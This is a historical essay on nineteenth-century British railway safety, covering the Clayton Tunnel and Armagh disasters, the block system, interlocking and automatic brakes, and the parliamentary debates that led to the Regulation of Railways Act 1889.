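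| Minutes after the first train reached the tunnel | The trains | The signalmen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first train enters at 25 to 30 miles an hour. | The distant signal fails to turn to danger. Killick telegraphs "train in". |
| About 3 | The second train passes the clear signal and enters the tunnel. | Killick waves his red flag at the last moment. Brown then reports the first train out. |
| 3 to 7 | The second driver, Scott, has seen the flag. He stops in the tunnel and begins to reverse. | Killick telegraphs "train in" for the second train, then asks whether it is out. Brown thinks he means the first and answers yes. |
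| About 7 | The third train enters at about 25 miles an hour and hits the second, some 200 yards inside. | Killick has cleared his signal and shown the white flag. |

The collision killed 23 people and injured 176.

At 25 to 30 miles an hour, the first train needed about three minutes to get through the tunnel, and the second arrived about three minutes behind it. A full five-minute gap would probably have given Brown time to report the first train out. But the station master had often sent trains off closer together than the rule allowed, and the traffic manager didn't know, because nobody at Brighton had to write down departure times. Killick had no warning of the second train. If the company had used the block system all the way from Brighton, he would have known it was coming and had his signals ready.

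The telegraph caused the fatal misunderstanding. One needle served both tracks and swung back to upright after each message, so it didn't show whether the tunnel was occupied, and Brown had to remember. When Killick asked about "the train", Brown couldn't tell from the question or the instrument which train he meant.

Brown denied this. He said that no question had reached him before the collision, and that he had misunderstood Killick's first message reporting the collision. Tyler preferred Killick's account, partly because Killick was unlikely to have cleared his signal without a reply. Tyler was less willing to believe Scott, who denied reversing his train although other witnesses proved that he had.

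None of these men was reckless. Killick had stopped the second train, though Tyler thought a more prudent man would have waited longer before asking about it. Scott's rules required him to stay where he was and send the guard back, but he reversed because he thought it safer than going on. Tyler called this an error on the side of "over caution".

Tyler then ranked the causes. He put the company's system of working first, with its single needle, lack of record books and use of time intervals. The signalmen's mistakes came second, because the system had made them likely. The faulty signal and Scott's decision to reverse came last, as neither would have done any harm if the signalmen had kept the third train out. The criminal case, by contrast, was against an individual. Legg, the assistant station master, was charged with manslaughter for sending the trains off too close together, but a jury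 at Lewes threw out the case.

To prevent a repeat of the mistake, Tyler wanted a separate needle for each track, which the signalman at the far end would pin at "line blocked" until the train came out. Brown would then have seen from the needle that the line was blocked, and Killick could not have moved it. The signalmen would use a third needle for questions and conversation. Tyler also criticised their 24-hour Sunday shifts, although Brown and Killick had only just come on duty.

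### Interlocking

A signalman at a junction has a lever for each signal and each set of points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Without interlocking, he can signal an express to proceed while the points are set for a siding, or send two trains onto paths that cross.

Interlocking connects the levers through sliding bars, cut so that moving one lever blocks others. Suppose a goods train needs to leave a siding and join the main line. The signalman can't move the points until he has set the main-line signals to danger. Once he has moved the points, the bars hold those signals at danger until he puts the points back. If he forgets a step or takes the steps in the wrong order, the lever he pulls won't move.

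The inspectors came to this idea through accidents at facing points, where a train meets a fork in the track. Galton counted ten in 1856. Eight involved points meant to return to the right position by themselves. On the Waterford and Limerick Railway, nobody had oiled the points, and a mail train ran into a siding. Galton recommended that staff lock such points in place whenever a train passed at speed, and that a signal attached to them show the driver which way they were set.

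After 11 people died in a collision at Kirtlebridge in Scotland in 1872, Tyler wrote that station staff doing rough and varied work were bound to make mistakes, and that interlocking would make this kind of mistake "impossible or harmless". But mechanical interlocking doesn't detect trains, so a signalman can still let a train onto a track where another is standing. It also can't help if a driver sees a danger signal but can't stop in time.

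### Continuous brakes

In the 1850s a train had very few brakes for its weight, usually one on the tender (the fuel and water wagon behind the engine) and others in the guards' vans. In an emergency the driver whistled and relied on the guards to hear him and apply their brakes. Galton reviewed the year's collisions and thought drivers could have avoided a very large majority of them if they had been able to stop within 300 or 400 yards. He wanted brakes on the passenger carriages, with as many as possible under one person's control.

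A continuous brake does this, and the two main kinds differ in what happens when something breaks. In a simple (non-automatic) vacuum brake, the driver sucks air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and the vacuum pulls the brakes on. If the pipe splits or the carriages come apart, air leaks in and the brakes won't work. The driver may not discover the fault until he tries to stop.

An automatic brake uses the pipe to hold the brakes off. In the version designed by the American engineer George Westinghouse, a pump on the engine fills the pipe with compressed air and also charges a small tank on each carriage. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure opens a valve on each carriage, and air from the tank pushes the brake blocks against the wheels. A burst pipe or a broken coupling also releases the air, so if the train divides, both halves stop without anyone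 acting. Many people died at Armagh in 1889 because their train's brakes did not work this way. The disadvantage of the automatic brake is that a minor leak can stop a train that is otherwise sound.

By the late 1870s the Board had issued a list of requirements for brakes. Charles Francis Adams, a former railway commissioner in Massachusetts, thought they pointed almost directly to Westinghouse's design. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), he called the contest that followed between rival inventors the "battle of the brakes". The outcome mattered to railway companies because they regularly ran each other's carriages, and a continuous brake works only if the connections match.

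Better brakes also made the block system more effective. On two of the lines where Galton found collisions despite the telegraph, signalmen had set signals to danger but the trains were too heavy to stop in time. Twenty years later, Tyler was still reporting that drivers ran past distant signals at speed because they expected the line beyond to be clear.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Time intervals had once been official advice. In February 1842, the Board's officers praised precautions that included "proper intervals between successive trains". They also blamed bad weather for several of the worst recent accidents, according to a passage reprinted by The Victorian Web (2018). Time intervals were probably better than no rule, but traffic became heavier and the difference in speed between trains grew. In May 1851, according to Hansard, an MP blamed short intervals for a run of fatal accidents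 and asked whether the Board could do anything about them. The inspectors also became less willing to accept bad luck as an explanation. Tyler wrote that none of the 159 train accidents investigated in 1871 was purely accidental.

The inspectors were less sure about automatic equipment. Tyler had never recommended self-acting signals like the one at Clayton for general use, because he feared that men who saw them work almost every time would stop watching for failures. The Brighton company used a similar argument against him after the collision, saying that better mechanical safeguards would make its staff less alert. Tyler instead preferred devices that required the signalman to act and then held the setting he had chosen, such as the pinned needle. Galton thought self-acting points were unsafe on a main line, while his colleague Lieutenant-Colonel George Wynne wrote in an 1856 Board of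 Trade report that weighted points added safety where they steered a train away from an obstruction.

Tyler was too confident about the telegraph. After Clayton he wrote that under a good system the chance of such a misunderstanding would be "very remote indeed". On 29 August 1873 a train stopped in a tunnel on London's Metropolitan Railway, which used the block system. A flustered signalman reported the line clear and let another train run into it. Adams counted 86 rear-end collisions that the Board investigated between 1870 and 1878, though not all happened under the block system. Yolland was more careful. He told a House of Lords committee in 1873 that people would make mistakes under any system, but that the block system certainly made collisions between following trains less likely.

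The inspectors disagreed most deeply over whether the state should make companies use these remedies. Galton argued against it in 1857. He wrote that railway management was still changing, and that a standard fixed by Parliament would hold back improvement and relieve managers of responsibility without placing it on anyone else. He believed prompt public reports would do more, because shareholders had to pay for accidents and would press their directors. In 1873, after nearly two decades of seeing such reports sent to companies, Yolland told the Lords committee that he did not think companies would adopt the block system if left alone.

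## Did the companies follow advice they were free to ignore?

By the end of 1885, British railway companies used the block system on about nine-tenths of their double-track lines, although no law required it on lines already open. Tyler had begun recommending it almost thirty years earlier. Passengers were much safer by then, but advice was only one of the pressures on the companies. Parliament had threatened several times to legislate, and the block system also helped busy lines handle their traffic. Some of the worst-equipped companies held out until they had further accidents or needed new powers from Parliament.

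### Slow progress before 1873

In February 1865 an MP asked whether the government would act on an 1858 report by a Commons committee, which had recommended using the telegraph to control the dispatch of trains. The minister in charge of the Board of Trade saw no need for a law. According to Hansard, he said that the main railways already used the telegraph this way and that he had no doubt the rest would follow. He did not want to "shield" the companies from their responsibility for safety.

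He was too optimistic about the pace. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records the mileage each company worked on the block system, as Selwin-Ibbetson gave it to the Commons in March 1871. Six of the largest companies used the system on 617 of their 6,118 miles, or about a tenth. The London and North Western had it on 69 of its 1,477 miles, and the North Eastern did not use it at all. The minister may have been counting looser ways of working by telegraph. Some smaller companies had already gone much further, and the London, Chatham and Dover used the block system on all its 139 miles.

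The inspectors had recommended block working 28 times in 1868 and 1869, and another 25 times in 1870. Even when a company adopted it, the inspectors' advice may not have been the reason. The Great Western had 368 miles of block working in 1870, more than the other five large companies put together. Its witness told a Commons committee that year that the Board's recommendations had not led the company to adopt any of it. He may have been reluctant to give the Board credit, but the companies had reasons of their own. Sir Joseph Pease, a director of the North Eastern, said in 1886 that block working had made traffic easier to handle as well as safer.

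Advice seems to have worked best when it was cheap to follow. After a collision killed three people at Caterham Junction in April 1866, Yolland blamed the practice of starting trains by hand signal. Within a month, a minister told the Commons that the Brighton company was giving it up, according to Hansard. But at Preston, the Board complained many times to the two companies that shared the station about its general condition, and Tyler eventually wrote that it was useless to recommend any partial alteration.

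Selwin-Ibbetson also said that several superintendents had told him that when they passed on the Board's suggestions, head office replied that they were becoming troublesome. In 1873, however, he told the Commons that one or two directors had told him the 1871 debate had helped. Some directors had long wanted the block system, they said, but their colleagues had overruled them because of the cost, and the publicity had strengthened their position. These are a campaigner's anecdotes, but they suggest that public criticism could move a company that was legally free to ignore it.

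### Walton Junction, 1862 and 1867

Tyler reported on an accident at Warrington in 1862 and recommended changes. Just south of Warrington, at Walton Junction, the London and North Western's line to Crewe and London met the line to Chester. On 29 June 1867 a coal train was moving onto the Chester line there as a passenger train from Liverpool approached on its way to London. Its driver saw the coal train but did not slow down, because he expected it to be out of his way in time. Nobody had set the points back for the London line, so the passenger train ran into the rear of the coal train. The collision killed eight people and injured 33.

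Yolland investigated the collision. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons that July that Yolland believed Tyler's recommendations would have prevented it unless the passenger driver had disobeyed signals. The company had had five years to carry out those recommendations. The coroner's jury blamed the pointsman, John Rowson, for neglect of duty, and he faced a manslaughter charge. But the jury also asked the company to adopt a new system of signals and points at the junction.

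The MP asked whether the government would now take powers to compel companies to act. Stephen Cave, the Board's vice-president, doubted that this would make the public safer, because it would shift responsibility from the company to the government. He thought companies already had a strong reason to listen. In his view, if a company deliberately ignored an inspector and people died, a jury was bound to take that into account, and might some day return a verdict of manslaughter against the managers as well as their employee.

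This was a serious argument, but it depended on juries doing something they had not yet done. Nineteen years later Channing asked the Commons when anyone had heard of a railway director standing trial after a fatal accident. Several directors spoke in the debate, but none offered an example. Channing said that inquests had repeatedly returned manslaughter verdicts against signalmen, pointsmen and drivers, some exhausted by long hours, although juries at the higher courts often acquitted them.

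### The returns of 1873 and 1878

In 1873 Lord Buckhurst (soon afterwards Earl De La Warr) introduced a Bill to make the block system and interlocking compulsory. A House of Lords committee heard that a dozen companies were already introducing them, and advised against proceeding with the Bill that year. In its report, quoted in Hansard, the committee relied on the "great exertions" of the companies. But it asked the Board to collect figures on their progress, so that Parliament could decide later whether to make them move faster.

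Chichester Fortescue, who headed the Board, agreed to this. Under the 1873 Act, companies had to report how much of their network had block working and interlocking. An Act of 1878 required similar returns for continuous brakes. The companies could still refuse the equipment, but they now had to disclose that they had, and they knew why Parliament wanted the information.

In November 1873 Fortescue also sent all the companies a circular urging them to test new safety devices and to adopt "without undue delay" those that worked. The Duke of Richmond, speaking for the next government, complained that each company had replied as though the circular could not possibly apply to it. Fortescue, by then Lord Carlingford, thought this unfair. He said that almost all the companies had promised further efforts, and that the state's job was to make sure they kept their promises within a reasonable time.

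By one measure, most companies did. Anthony Mundella, who headed the Board in 1886, told the Commons that at the end of 1885 the block system was in use on 9,583 of 10,479 miles of double-track line. He called this over 92 per cent, though it works out at 91. His figures cover the whole country and Selwin-Ibbetson's cover only six companies, so they are not strictly comparable, but use of the block system had clearly grown very substantially since 1870.

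Mundella said the remaining lines belonged to very poor companies, which would struggle to raise the money. He knew of two railways that ran side by side. One was well equipped, while the other paid no dividend, had no working interlocking and suffered repeated accidents. The Board could not interfere until the second company applied to Parliament for new powers. Chamberlain then made it install the equipment.

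### How much safer did passengers become?

Mundella also reported that the number of passengers killed while travelling had fallen from 76 in 1874 to 6 in 1885. That is a drop of 92 per cent while traffic was growing, but both years were exceptional. Comparing 1875 with 1884 would have shown a rise from 17 to 31. One disaster could account for most of a year's total. The accident at Penistone killed 24 people in 1884, and the fall of the Tay Bridge caused nearly all of the 75 deaths in 1879.

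Averages over several years are more reliable. In 1877 Viscount Bury told the Lords that train accidents had caused 155 deaths from 1872 to 1875, during which passengers made 1,863 million journeys. Hansard also records the injury rate he gave. Mundella's figures for 1880 to 1885 total 118 deaths and 4,450 injuries. His death rates imply about 580 million journeys in 1880 and 700 million in 1885, so the last row of this table is based on an assumed average of 640 million a year. The figures for 1864 come from the minister's answer of February 1865.

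| Period | Passengers killed per year | Journeys per death | Journeys per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 14 | 15.7 million | 316,000 |
| 1872–75 | 39 | 12 million | 329,000 |
| 1880–85 | 20 | about 33 million | about 860,000 |

On these figures, the risks of death and injury on each journey both fell by more than 60 per cent between the early 1870s and the early 1880s. The improvement was therefore real, though smaller than Mundella's choice of years implied. The injury figures are better evidence because hundreds of passengers were hurt every year, so a single crash affected the total less.

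The timing also fits the inspectors' argument. Travel was no safer in 1872–75 than in 1864, and during those years most of the large companies were slow to adopt the block system. Travel became safer once the equipment spread. The comparison with 1864 is less certain than the one with later years, because the 1871 Act required companies to report accidents more fully, so the earlier figures may be too low.

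These averages can't show which change did the most good, because block working, interlocking and continuous brakes all spread at about the same time, and companies were making other improvements too. The London and North Western had laid four tracks on part of its network, with safety in mind according to one of its directors. The Caledonian Railway paid its staff about £10,000 a year in bonuses for avoiding accidents. Carlingford believed that accidents had increased in the early 1870s mainly because traffic had outgrown the tracks and sidings. If so, some of the later improvement came from companies adding enough track and sidings to catch up with the traffic.

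The averages also don't show what persuaded the companies to change. The inspectors had been recommending the same remedies since the 1850s, but progress was fastest after Parliament began asking for figures and debating Bills. The threat of a law therefore probably mattered, although the companies were also richer and busier by then and might have bought some of the equipment anyway.

### What the returns left out

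Channing, whose Bill prompted the 1886 debate, didn't trust the returns. He said companies reported lines as worked on the absolute block system when staff regularly set its rule aside. On several important lines they let a second train into an occupied section with a warning or a "caution ticket". At Chester they had allowed two excursion trains to approach each other on converging tracks in this way, and the trains collided. Even the Railway Clearing House, the companies' joint organisation, had a rule that let goods trains that were shunting pass a signal box into a section that was not clear.

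Mundella's 91 per cent is therefore best read as the share of double-track line where companies said they used the block system. Channing gave examples but no total, so we don't know how much lower the true figure was. His objection is serious because, on lines like those he cited, the companies were in practice using the weaker, permissive form. The 91 per cent also excludes single-track lines, where trains run in both directions on the same rails and a mistake can cause a head-on collision.

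Channing's denial that accidents had fallen substantially was weaker, since passenger casualties plainly had fallen. But he also argued that the trend did not matter, because Parliament should ask whether the accidents that still happened were preventable. The inspectors themselves said that many were. In 1882, for example, an inspector reporting on an accident at Cowdenbeath in Scotland wrote that the Board had repeatedly urged the North British Railway to adopt the block system on its branches in Fife. The company had neglected to do so, and there had been one fatal accident after another. Channing did not know whether it had since complied. He asked why passengers should have had to wait for repeated disasters to bring about a change that the inspectors had already recommended.

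### Compensation and the cost of safety

Supporters of the existing system relied heavily on compensation. If a company had to pay for every passenger it injured, they argued, it would buy safety equipment out of self-interest. In his 1873 speech, which Hansard prints, Selwin-Ibbetson tried to show that the sums already came close to working:

| Company | Yearly cost of completing the block system, including interest | Compensation paid in 1871 |
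|---|---|---|
| Midland | £58,850 | £46,670 |
| Great Northern | £19,924 | £24,190 |

On these estimates, the Great Northern would have saved money and the Midland would have lost about £12,000 a year. But the comparison assumes that the block system would have ended all claims, which no one expected. The costs were also uncertain. The Midland's manager estimated yearly upkeep at about £100 a mile, while the Great Northern's engineer estimated it at £28.

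The lower estimate proved far too low. In 1886 Pease said that the block system cost the Great Northern about £120,000 a year to operate, six times what its engineer's estimate had implied. Growth in traffic may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company that looked only at its compensation bill would have had little reason to spend that much.

Channing made a similar point with different figures. He said that running a train for a mile cost a company between 2s. 6d. and a little over 3s., of which compensation for injuries made up between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny. He called this less than 1 per cent of working costs. A halfpenny is about 1.5 per cent, but the sum was small either way.

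J. C. Bolton, who was connected with the Caledonian, replied that an average hides the damage a single disaster can do. One recent accident had cost his company £55,000, although the train's fares came to only about £10. The payment equalled about 1 per cent of dividend, which shareholders noticed. Both men had a point, because a serious accident could hurt a company badly, but directors who expected to avoid one could put off spending on prevention.

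### The directors and the rival brakes

Pease objected to the suggestion that directors did not care about safety. He said his company investigated every accident that caused injury or damage, and that the industry was adopting the equipment Channing wanted as quickly as it could. The difficulty with continuous brakes was choosing one. The companies had sent a delegation to France to study the brakes used there, and had brought back a van fitted with one for trials on English lines. Several designs were still competing, and Pease didn't suppose the Board wanted to choose between them.

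Channing thought the companies had already been given enough time. After brake trials at Newark, the Board had issued a circular asking for brakes that were continuous, automatic and instant in action. Yet nearly half of the London and North Western's rolling stock still had a brake that Channing called "antediluvian". He said the company was now fitting about half its stock with a vacuum brake much like the one that had failed at Penistone. David Plunket, one of its directors, answered that the highest authorities considered this brake the best yet invented.

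Leaving the choice of brake to the companies also cost money. Because their carriages ran over each other's lines, some companies had paid to fit two or even three different brakes to the same vehicle. The directors were right that it was hard to know which design would prove best, but each year of delay left more carriages with equipment that might have to be replaced.

### The argument over compulsion

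The main objection to compulsion, which Galton had raised in 1857, was that it would blur responsibility. A company chose its own equipment and paid if passengers were hurt. If the Board ordered it to install a particular system and the system failed, the company could say that it had only obeyed. Samuel Laing, a director, told a Commons committee that he would welcome orders from the Board because he would then feel free of responsibility. In 1873 another MP warned that Parliament would in fairness have to give up the £300,000 or £400,000 that companies paid each year for deaths and injuries.

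Tyler shared this view. He believed that "dual management" by a company and a government department would destroy efficiency and cause constant difficulty. The Marquess of Salisbury made a more cynical argument in 1874. He told the Lords that a manager who had to work a system he disliked would want it to fail and would blame it for the next accident.

Selwin-Ibbetson answered that the Board already gave such orders. It would not let a new passenger line open without interlocking, and he did not think that requiring the same of an old line would create a new kind of responsibility. The Midland's manager, James Allport, had given a good example in 1870. His company disagreed with the inspectors about interlocking and resisted it until the Board refused to let a line open without it. By 1873 Selwin-Ibbetson was praising the Midland as one of the companies doing most to introduce the block system.

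Keeping the Board weak had not kept responsibility clear, either. After an accident at Nuneaton, the chairman of the railway company told his shareholders that the Board was as responsible for railway accidents as the companies were, even though it had no power to order changes on existing lines.

Galton's second objection was that compulsion would hold back invention. Tyler told the Royal Commission of 1874 that it would be extremely unwise to make the Board choose between rival brakes, and that companies would stop improving their equipment if a tribunal could overrule them. Edward Stanhope, an MP, repeated the point in 1886, saying that Channing's Bill would fix existing systems in place.

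This argument is strongest for brakes, which engineers were still improving. It is weaker for the block system, because a law could have required companies to allow only one train in a section at a time and left them to choose the instruments. The Board tried something similar for brakes when its circular described what a brake must do. That did not entirely solve the problem if, as Adams thought, the requirements came close to describing Westinghouse's brake.

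Some railwaymen doubted that the inspectors knew enough. Sir Edward Watkin told the South Eastern's shareholders in 1872 that he could hardly bear the "insolent interference" of military engineers who had never earned a shilling in business. Henry Robertson, an MP who had built railways in Wales, said more politely that a new inspector might have spent years in charge of a dock at Malta and would blunder for a while before he learned the work. Robertson also thought the Board's standards were too expensive for poor rural lines, where trains ran slowly and needed fewer precautions.

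Yolland investigated the same kinds of accident as Tyler but came to the opposite conclusion. In one report he hoped that Parliament would either make the absolute block system compulsory on every railway or empower a government department to do so. Tyler himself had written that the richest and most powerful companies had most neglected well-known precautions, often where their traffic was heaviest. This is a problem for his case against compulsion, because those companies could afford the equipment and had received the advice many times.

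Tyler also had a connection with the industry. Julian Goldsmid, an MP who opposed new powers, told the Commons in 1873 that Tyler was an active director of the Grand Trunk Railway of Canada, which did not use the block system. Goldsmid raised this to cast doubt on Tyler's enthusiasm for the system, but it does not show that the connection influenced Tyler's views on compulsion.

### The Royal Commission of 1874–77

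De La Warr did not accept the Lords committee's decision to wait. In April 1874 he asked for a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, into how the railways were run. The government agreed to a narrower inquiry into the causes of accidents and whether new laws could remove them. The commissioners asked about 40,000 questions and reported in February 1877.

The commissioners could not agree. According to the main report, it would be highly injudicious for Parliament to interfere in the details of railway management, yet the report's recommendations, as Bury complained, did just that. Only four commissioners signed it without comment. De La Warr, who had become chairman during the inquiry, wrote a separate report. The engineer Thomas Harrison signed the main report but disputed nearly every point in a report of his own, and Acton Ayrton refused to sign at all.

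Both sides could therefore cite the Commission. Bury relied on its general principle when he asked the Lords to declare that interference divided responsibility and so made accidents more likely. Channing relied on its recommendations, and told MPs in 1886 that the Commission had favoured the powers in his Bill.

Bury opposed giving officials a general power to issue orders, but he suggested that Parliament could write its requirements into an Act and let the Board excuse companies where it saw fit. Fortescue had drawn a similar distinction in 1873, when he said that a Bill naming the two devices would be better than one that left everything to the Board's discretion.

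The government went back to persuasion. In April 1877, according to Hansard, the minister in charge of the Board said he would find out what the companies would do voluntarily before deciding on any law. The brake returns followed in 1878. By 1886, according to Channing, Parliament had acted on only one of the Commission's recommendations, which was to give injured railway workers better rights to compensation. Chamberlain's 1884 Bill, which had wider powers, did not pass. Channing's Bill won a second reading without a vote and went to a committee. Mundella supported that step, though he was reluctant to take on all the responsibility the Bill would give his department.

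### What historians make of the inspectors

Historians disagree about how much Victorian inspectors achieved on the railways and in the other industries they watched. Oliver MacDonagh called the appointment of inspectors "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences". Henry Parris criticised much of MacDonagh's work but agreed that inspectors had a leading part in making new laws, including laws that extended their own powers. Bartrip's *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes both and is more sceptical about what inspection achieved. It uses civil service budgets to count how many inspectors the government employed.

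The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things, since inspectors can have a large influence on Parliament but little on the places they inspect. Railway inspectors' reports supplied most of the evidence for the Bills of the 1870s and 1880s, which supports Parris. But the inspectors did not all want more power, as the difference between Tyler and Yolland shows, and several large companies ignored their recommendations for years.

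The Board was also cautious with the powers it did have. *The regulation of railways by the government in Great Britain* (Parris, 1959), a study of 1840 to 1867, examines why the Board so rarely prosecuted a railway company.

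## Why did Parliament make safety equipment compulsory in 1889?

Parliament acted because a runaway train near Armagh killed about 80 people, and the inspector who investigated found that an automatic brake would almost certainly have saved them. The Board of Trade had been urging companies to fit such brakes for 12 years. Engineers learned very little from the disaster, but it gave the government a case that few MPs wanted to oppose, and the new Act passed only 79 days later. The Act mainly affected companies that had not yet adopted the safety equipment, though for brakes these were still a large part of the industry.

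### Armagh, 12 June 1889

About 940 people, most of them children, boarded a Sunday school excursion train from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint. Hutchinson's report, transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), describes the journey almost minute by minute.

The driver, Thomas McGrath, had two years' experience and had never driven on this line. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland had told him to expect 13 vehicles, but the train had 15. He objected, and by his account the station master replied that other drivers didn't grumble. James Elliott, the clerk in charge of the excursion, suggested that the engine of the next train, due out at 10.35, help push. McGrath decided he could manage alone, and Elliott dropped the idea.

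The excursion train left at 10.15 and climbed for about three miles, mostly on a gradient of 1 in 75. At 10.33 it stalled about 200 yards from the top. Elliott decided to send the first five vehicles to the next station, a mile and a half ahead, and have the engine come back for the other ten.

The train had a continuous brake, but only the simple vacuum kind, so a porter released the brakes on the rear ten vehicles when he disconnected the pipe between the fifth and sixth. Only a hand brake in the last van and some stones under the wheels then held them on the slope. When McGrath tried to start the front part, it rolled back a foot or so and bumped the rest. The sixth vehicle rode over its stone, the van could not hold the weight of the carriages, and all ten vehicles ran away towards Armagh.

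The 10.35 train had already left, more than 20 minutes behind the excursion. The company's rules required a gap of only ten minutes between passenger trains. Its crew saw the runaway carriages about 500 yards away and slowed from about 25 miles an hour to five. The carriages had covered a mile and a half and were probably travelling at about 40 miles an hour.

Hutchinson's report of 8 July listed 78 dead, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 injured. Later counts put the deaths at 80. The impact tore the engine from the 10.35 and disabled that train's vacuum brake too. The rest of the train rolled back in two parts, nearly causing a second collision before the driver and guard stopped them with hand brakes.

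### Where the chain could have broken

Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. The company's rules required a guard to stay in his van until he was sure his brake would hold, but Elliott had sent the guard out to put stones under the wheels. Elliott had divided the train to save time, but Hutchinson calculated that he would have lost hardly any time by waiting for the 10.35 train to push.

On 22 June Hutchinson repeated the journey with the same engine, 12 of the same vehicles, and weights in place of the passengers. The train climbed the hill at a steady 15 miles an hour. He then divided the train on the slope, and the hand brake in the rear van held ten vehicles even when the front part bumped them. He concluded that McGrath had mismanaged the engine, and that either the guard had not applied the brake fully or a passenger in the van had moved the handle.

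He could have stopped there, with a list of mistakes. Instead he went on to ask what would have made them harmless. His report points to a remedy at each stage:

| Stage | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The train stalls | A more experienced driver, or a push from the 10.35's engine |
| Elliott divides the train | Waiting for the 10.35, with a guard sent back to warn it |
| Ten vehicles begin to move | An automatic brake, or probably sprags (wooden bars put between the wheel spokes) |
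| The 10.35 leaves Armagh | The block system |

The automatic brake was the most reliable of these remedies, because when the porter disconnected the pipe, it would have applied the brakes instead of releasing them.

The block system would have reduced the harm without preventing the runaway. The line was a single track worked by staff and ticket. A driver needed a wooden staff to enter a section, or a ticket if another train was to follow him with the staff. As Byles explains in *First Principles of Railway Signalling*, an early twentieth-century handbook, this kept trains from meeting head-on but did not stop one from following another too closely. McGrath had the ticket and the driver of the 10.35 had the staff, so both were allowed in the section.

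Under the block system, the 10.35 would still have been at Armagh. The runaway carriages would have slowed on the level track near the station, then hit a stationary engine or run into the goods yard. Hutchinson thought the results would have been much less serious. He didn't suggest that interlocking would have made any difference, although the Act that followed also covered it.

### A known danger

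The company had already received this warning in 1878, when Hutchinson investigated a collision on the same railway between two parts of a train that had come apart. He told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision. The company answered that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake. In July 1889 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, who now headed the Board of Trade, confirmed to the Commons that the company had used that brake ever since.

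According to Hansard, he also confirmed that the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles, and that none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. The line from Armagh had opened in 1864, before the Board began to insist on the block system for new lines.

Other companies were behind too. On 18 June Channing put figures to Hicks Beach, who accepted them with one small correction. Hansard records that 18 per cent of the rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake, and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland 40 per cent had none. Among the four main Irish companies, the only automatic brakes were on one engine and six vehicles.

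The Board had set out those conditions in a circular of 30 August 1877, in which it told companies there was no reason for further delay. Its inspectors had since repeated the advice in reports on hundreds of accidents. Companies could also learn from each other, because the Brighton company had published how many times its automatic brakes had prevented a serious accident.

### From the accident to the Act

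Channing asked on 18 June whether the government would now legislate. He mentioned legislation Hicks Beach had already promised, so the government may have been planning some kind of Bill before Armagh. Hicks Beach replied that he would consider acting that session if Hutchinson's report showed that an automatic brake would have helped. He could do little that session, because the leader of the House had just ruled out new controversial business.

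Hutchinson therefore knew that a law might depend on his answer when he wrote it, and he had been recommending these brakes for at least 11 years. That could be a reason to distrust his conclusion, but anyone who understood the two brakes could check his reasoning, which rested on what each does when the pipe comes apart.

The first Bill went well beyond brakes and signals. It would have let the Board order companies to replace dangerous level crossings with bridges, and to fit goods wagons with couplings that men could work without stepping between the buffers. On 23 July Hicks Beach told MPs that he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to the coupling clauses. He offered to remove them if the House gave the Bill a second reading that night. Hansard shows that one member said "I object", which was enough to postpone the second reading.

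Trade unions had wanted such a law for years. Two days later Channing asked for a time when individual MPs could not block the Bill. According to Hansard, W. H. Smith, the leader of the House, answered that the Bill "must take its chance".

Hicks Beach dropped the first Bill and brought in a shorter one on 30 July. At its second reading on 2 August, he said it contained only safety measures that he believed nobody could object to. He read out Hutchinson's finding on the automatic brake, although the Board was withholding the full report from the public because railway staff faced criminal charges. A jury failed to agree on Elliott's guilt that month, and another acquitted him in October. The company received its printed copies of the report in November, more than two months after the Act passed.

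Hicks Beach also quoted the Board's report on the accidents of 1888, which attributed three of the 16 accidents at sidings to the lack of absolute block working and two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake. He wanted the power to force what he called "recalcitrant railway companies" to take such precautions.

The Bill met little resistance and passed its second reading without a vote. According to Hansard, someone at one point had the House counted to check that 40 members were present. John Brunner, an MP, repeated the old argument that officials should not choose equipment for people who understood it better, but he approved of using public opinion to press the companies.

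In committee, Channing proposed a milder coupling clause, based on a pole that Midland Railway workers already used to couple wagons from the side. He said it was the cheapest change possible and would save many lives. Hicks Beach rejected it because of promises he had made when he introduced the Bill. For the same reason, according to Hansard, he rejected clauses on footbridges or subways at busy stations and on a way for passengers to alert the crew.

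The House of Lords gave the Bill a second reading on 22 August, and the official text of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* dates royal assent to 30 August. That was 79 days after the accident and exactly 12 years after the Board's circular.

### What the Act allowed

Section 1, which the Irish Statute Book prints, did not itself require any company to do anything. It let the Board order a company, within a fixed time, to adopt the block system and interlocking on passenger lines and to use continuous brakes on passenger trains. Each brake had to meet five conditions:

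- It had to act instantly, and both the driver and the guards had to be able to apply it.
- It had to apply itself if its connection failed.
- It had to be capable of working on every vehicle in the train.
- Staff had to use it in daily running.
- Its materials had to be durable and easy to maintain.

According to Hansard, Lord Balfour told the Lords when presenting the Bill that several brakes already in use met all five conditions, and that the Board would accept any brake that did. This answered part of the objection that the state would favour one inventor over others. A company could still choose its supplier, but its brakes now had to work even when a train divided.

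The Board had to consider the nature and amount of a railway's traffic and hear the company before it made an order. It could also allow exceptions. If a company disobeyed, the Board could take it to the Railway and Canal Commission, a court for railway disputes, which would decide any penalty.

The Act also helped poor companies pay for work the Board had ordered. William Murphy, a Dublin MP who spoke for what he called "weak companies", proposed the clause that let them borrow the money. According to Hansard, they could pay interest of up to 5 per cent, and the new lenders could rank equally with existing ones or ahead of them. Investors who had already lent to a railway might therefore be repaid after the new lenders. Lord Morley thought this a very strong power and assumed that only extremely poor and small railways would use it.

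### What the disaster added

The Penistone accident of 1884 had exposed the weakness of the simple vacuum brake, but no law followed. The Armagh accident killed more than three times as many people, many of them children, and the government had said beforehand which finding would lead it to act. Once Hutchinson made that finding, the government could hardly go back to persuasion.

The timing also helped. By 1889 most large companies had already bought much of the equipment, so a law would cost them less than it would have in 1873. They may also have wanted their slower competitors to face the same expense, though no one who spoke in the Commons that August gave this as a reason.

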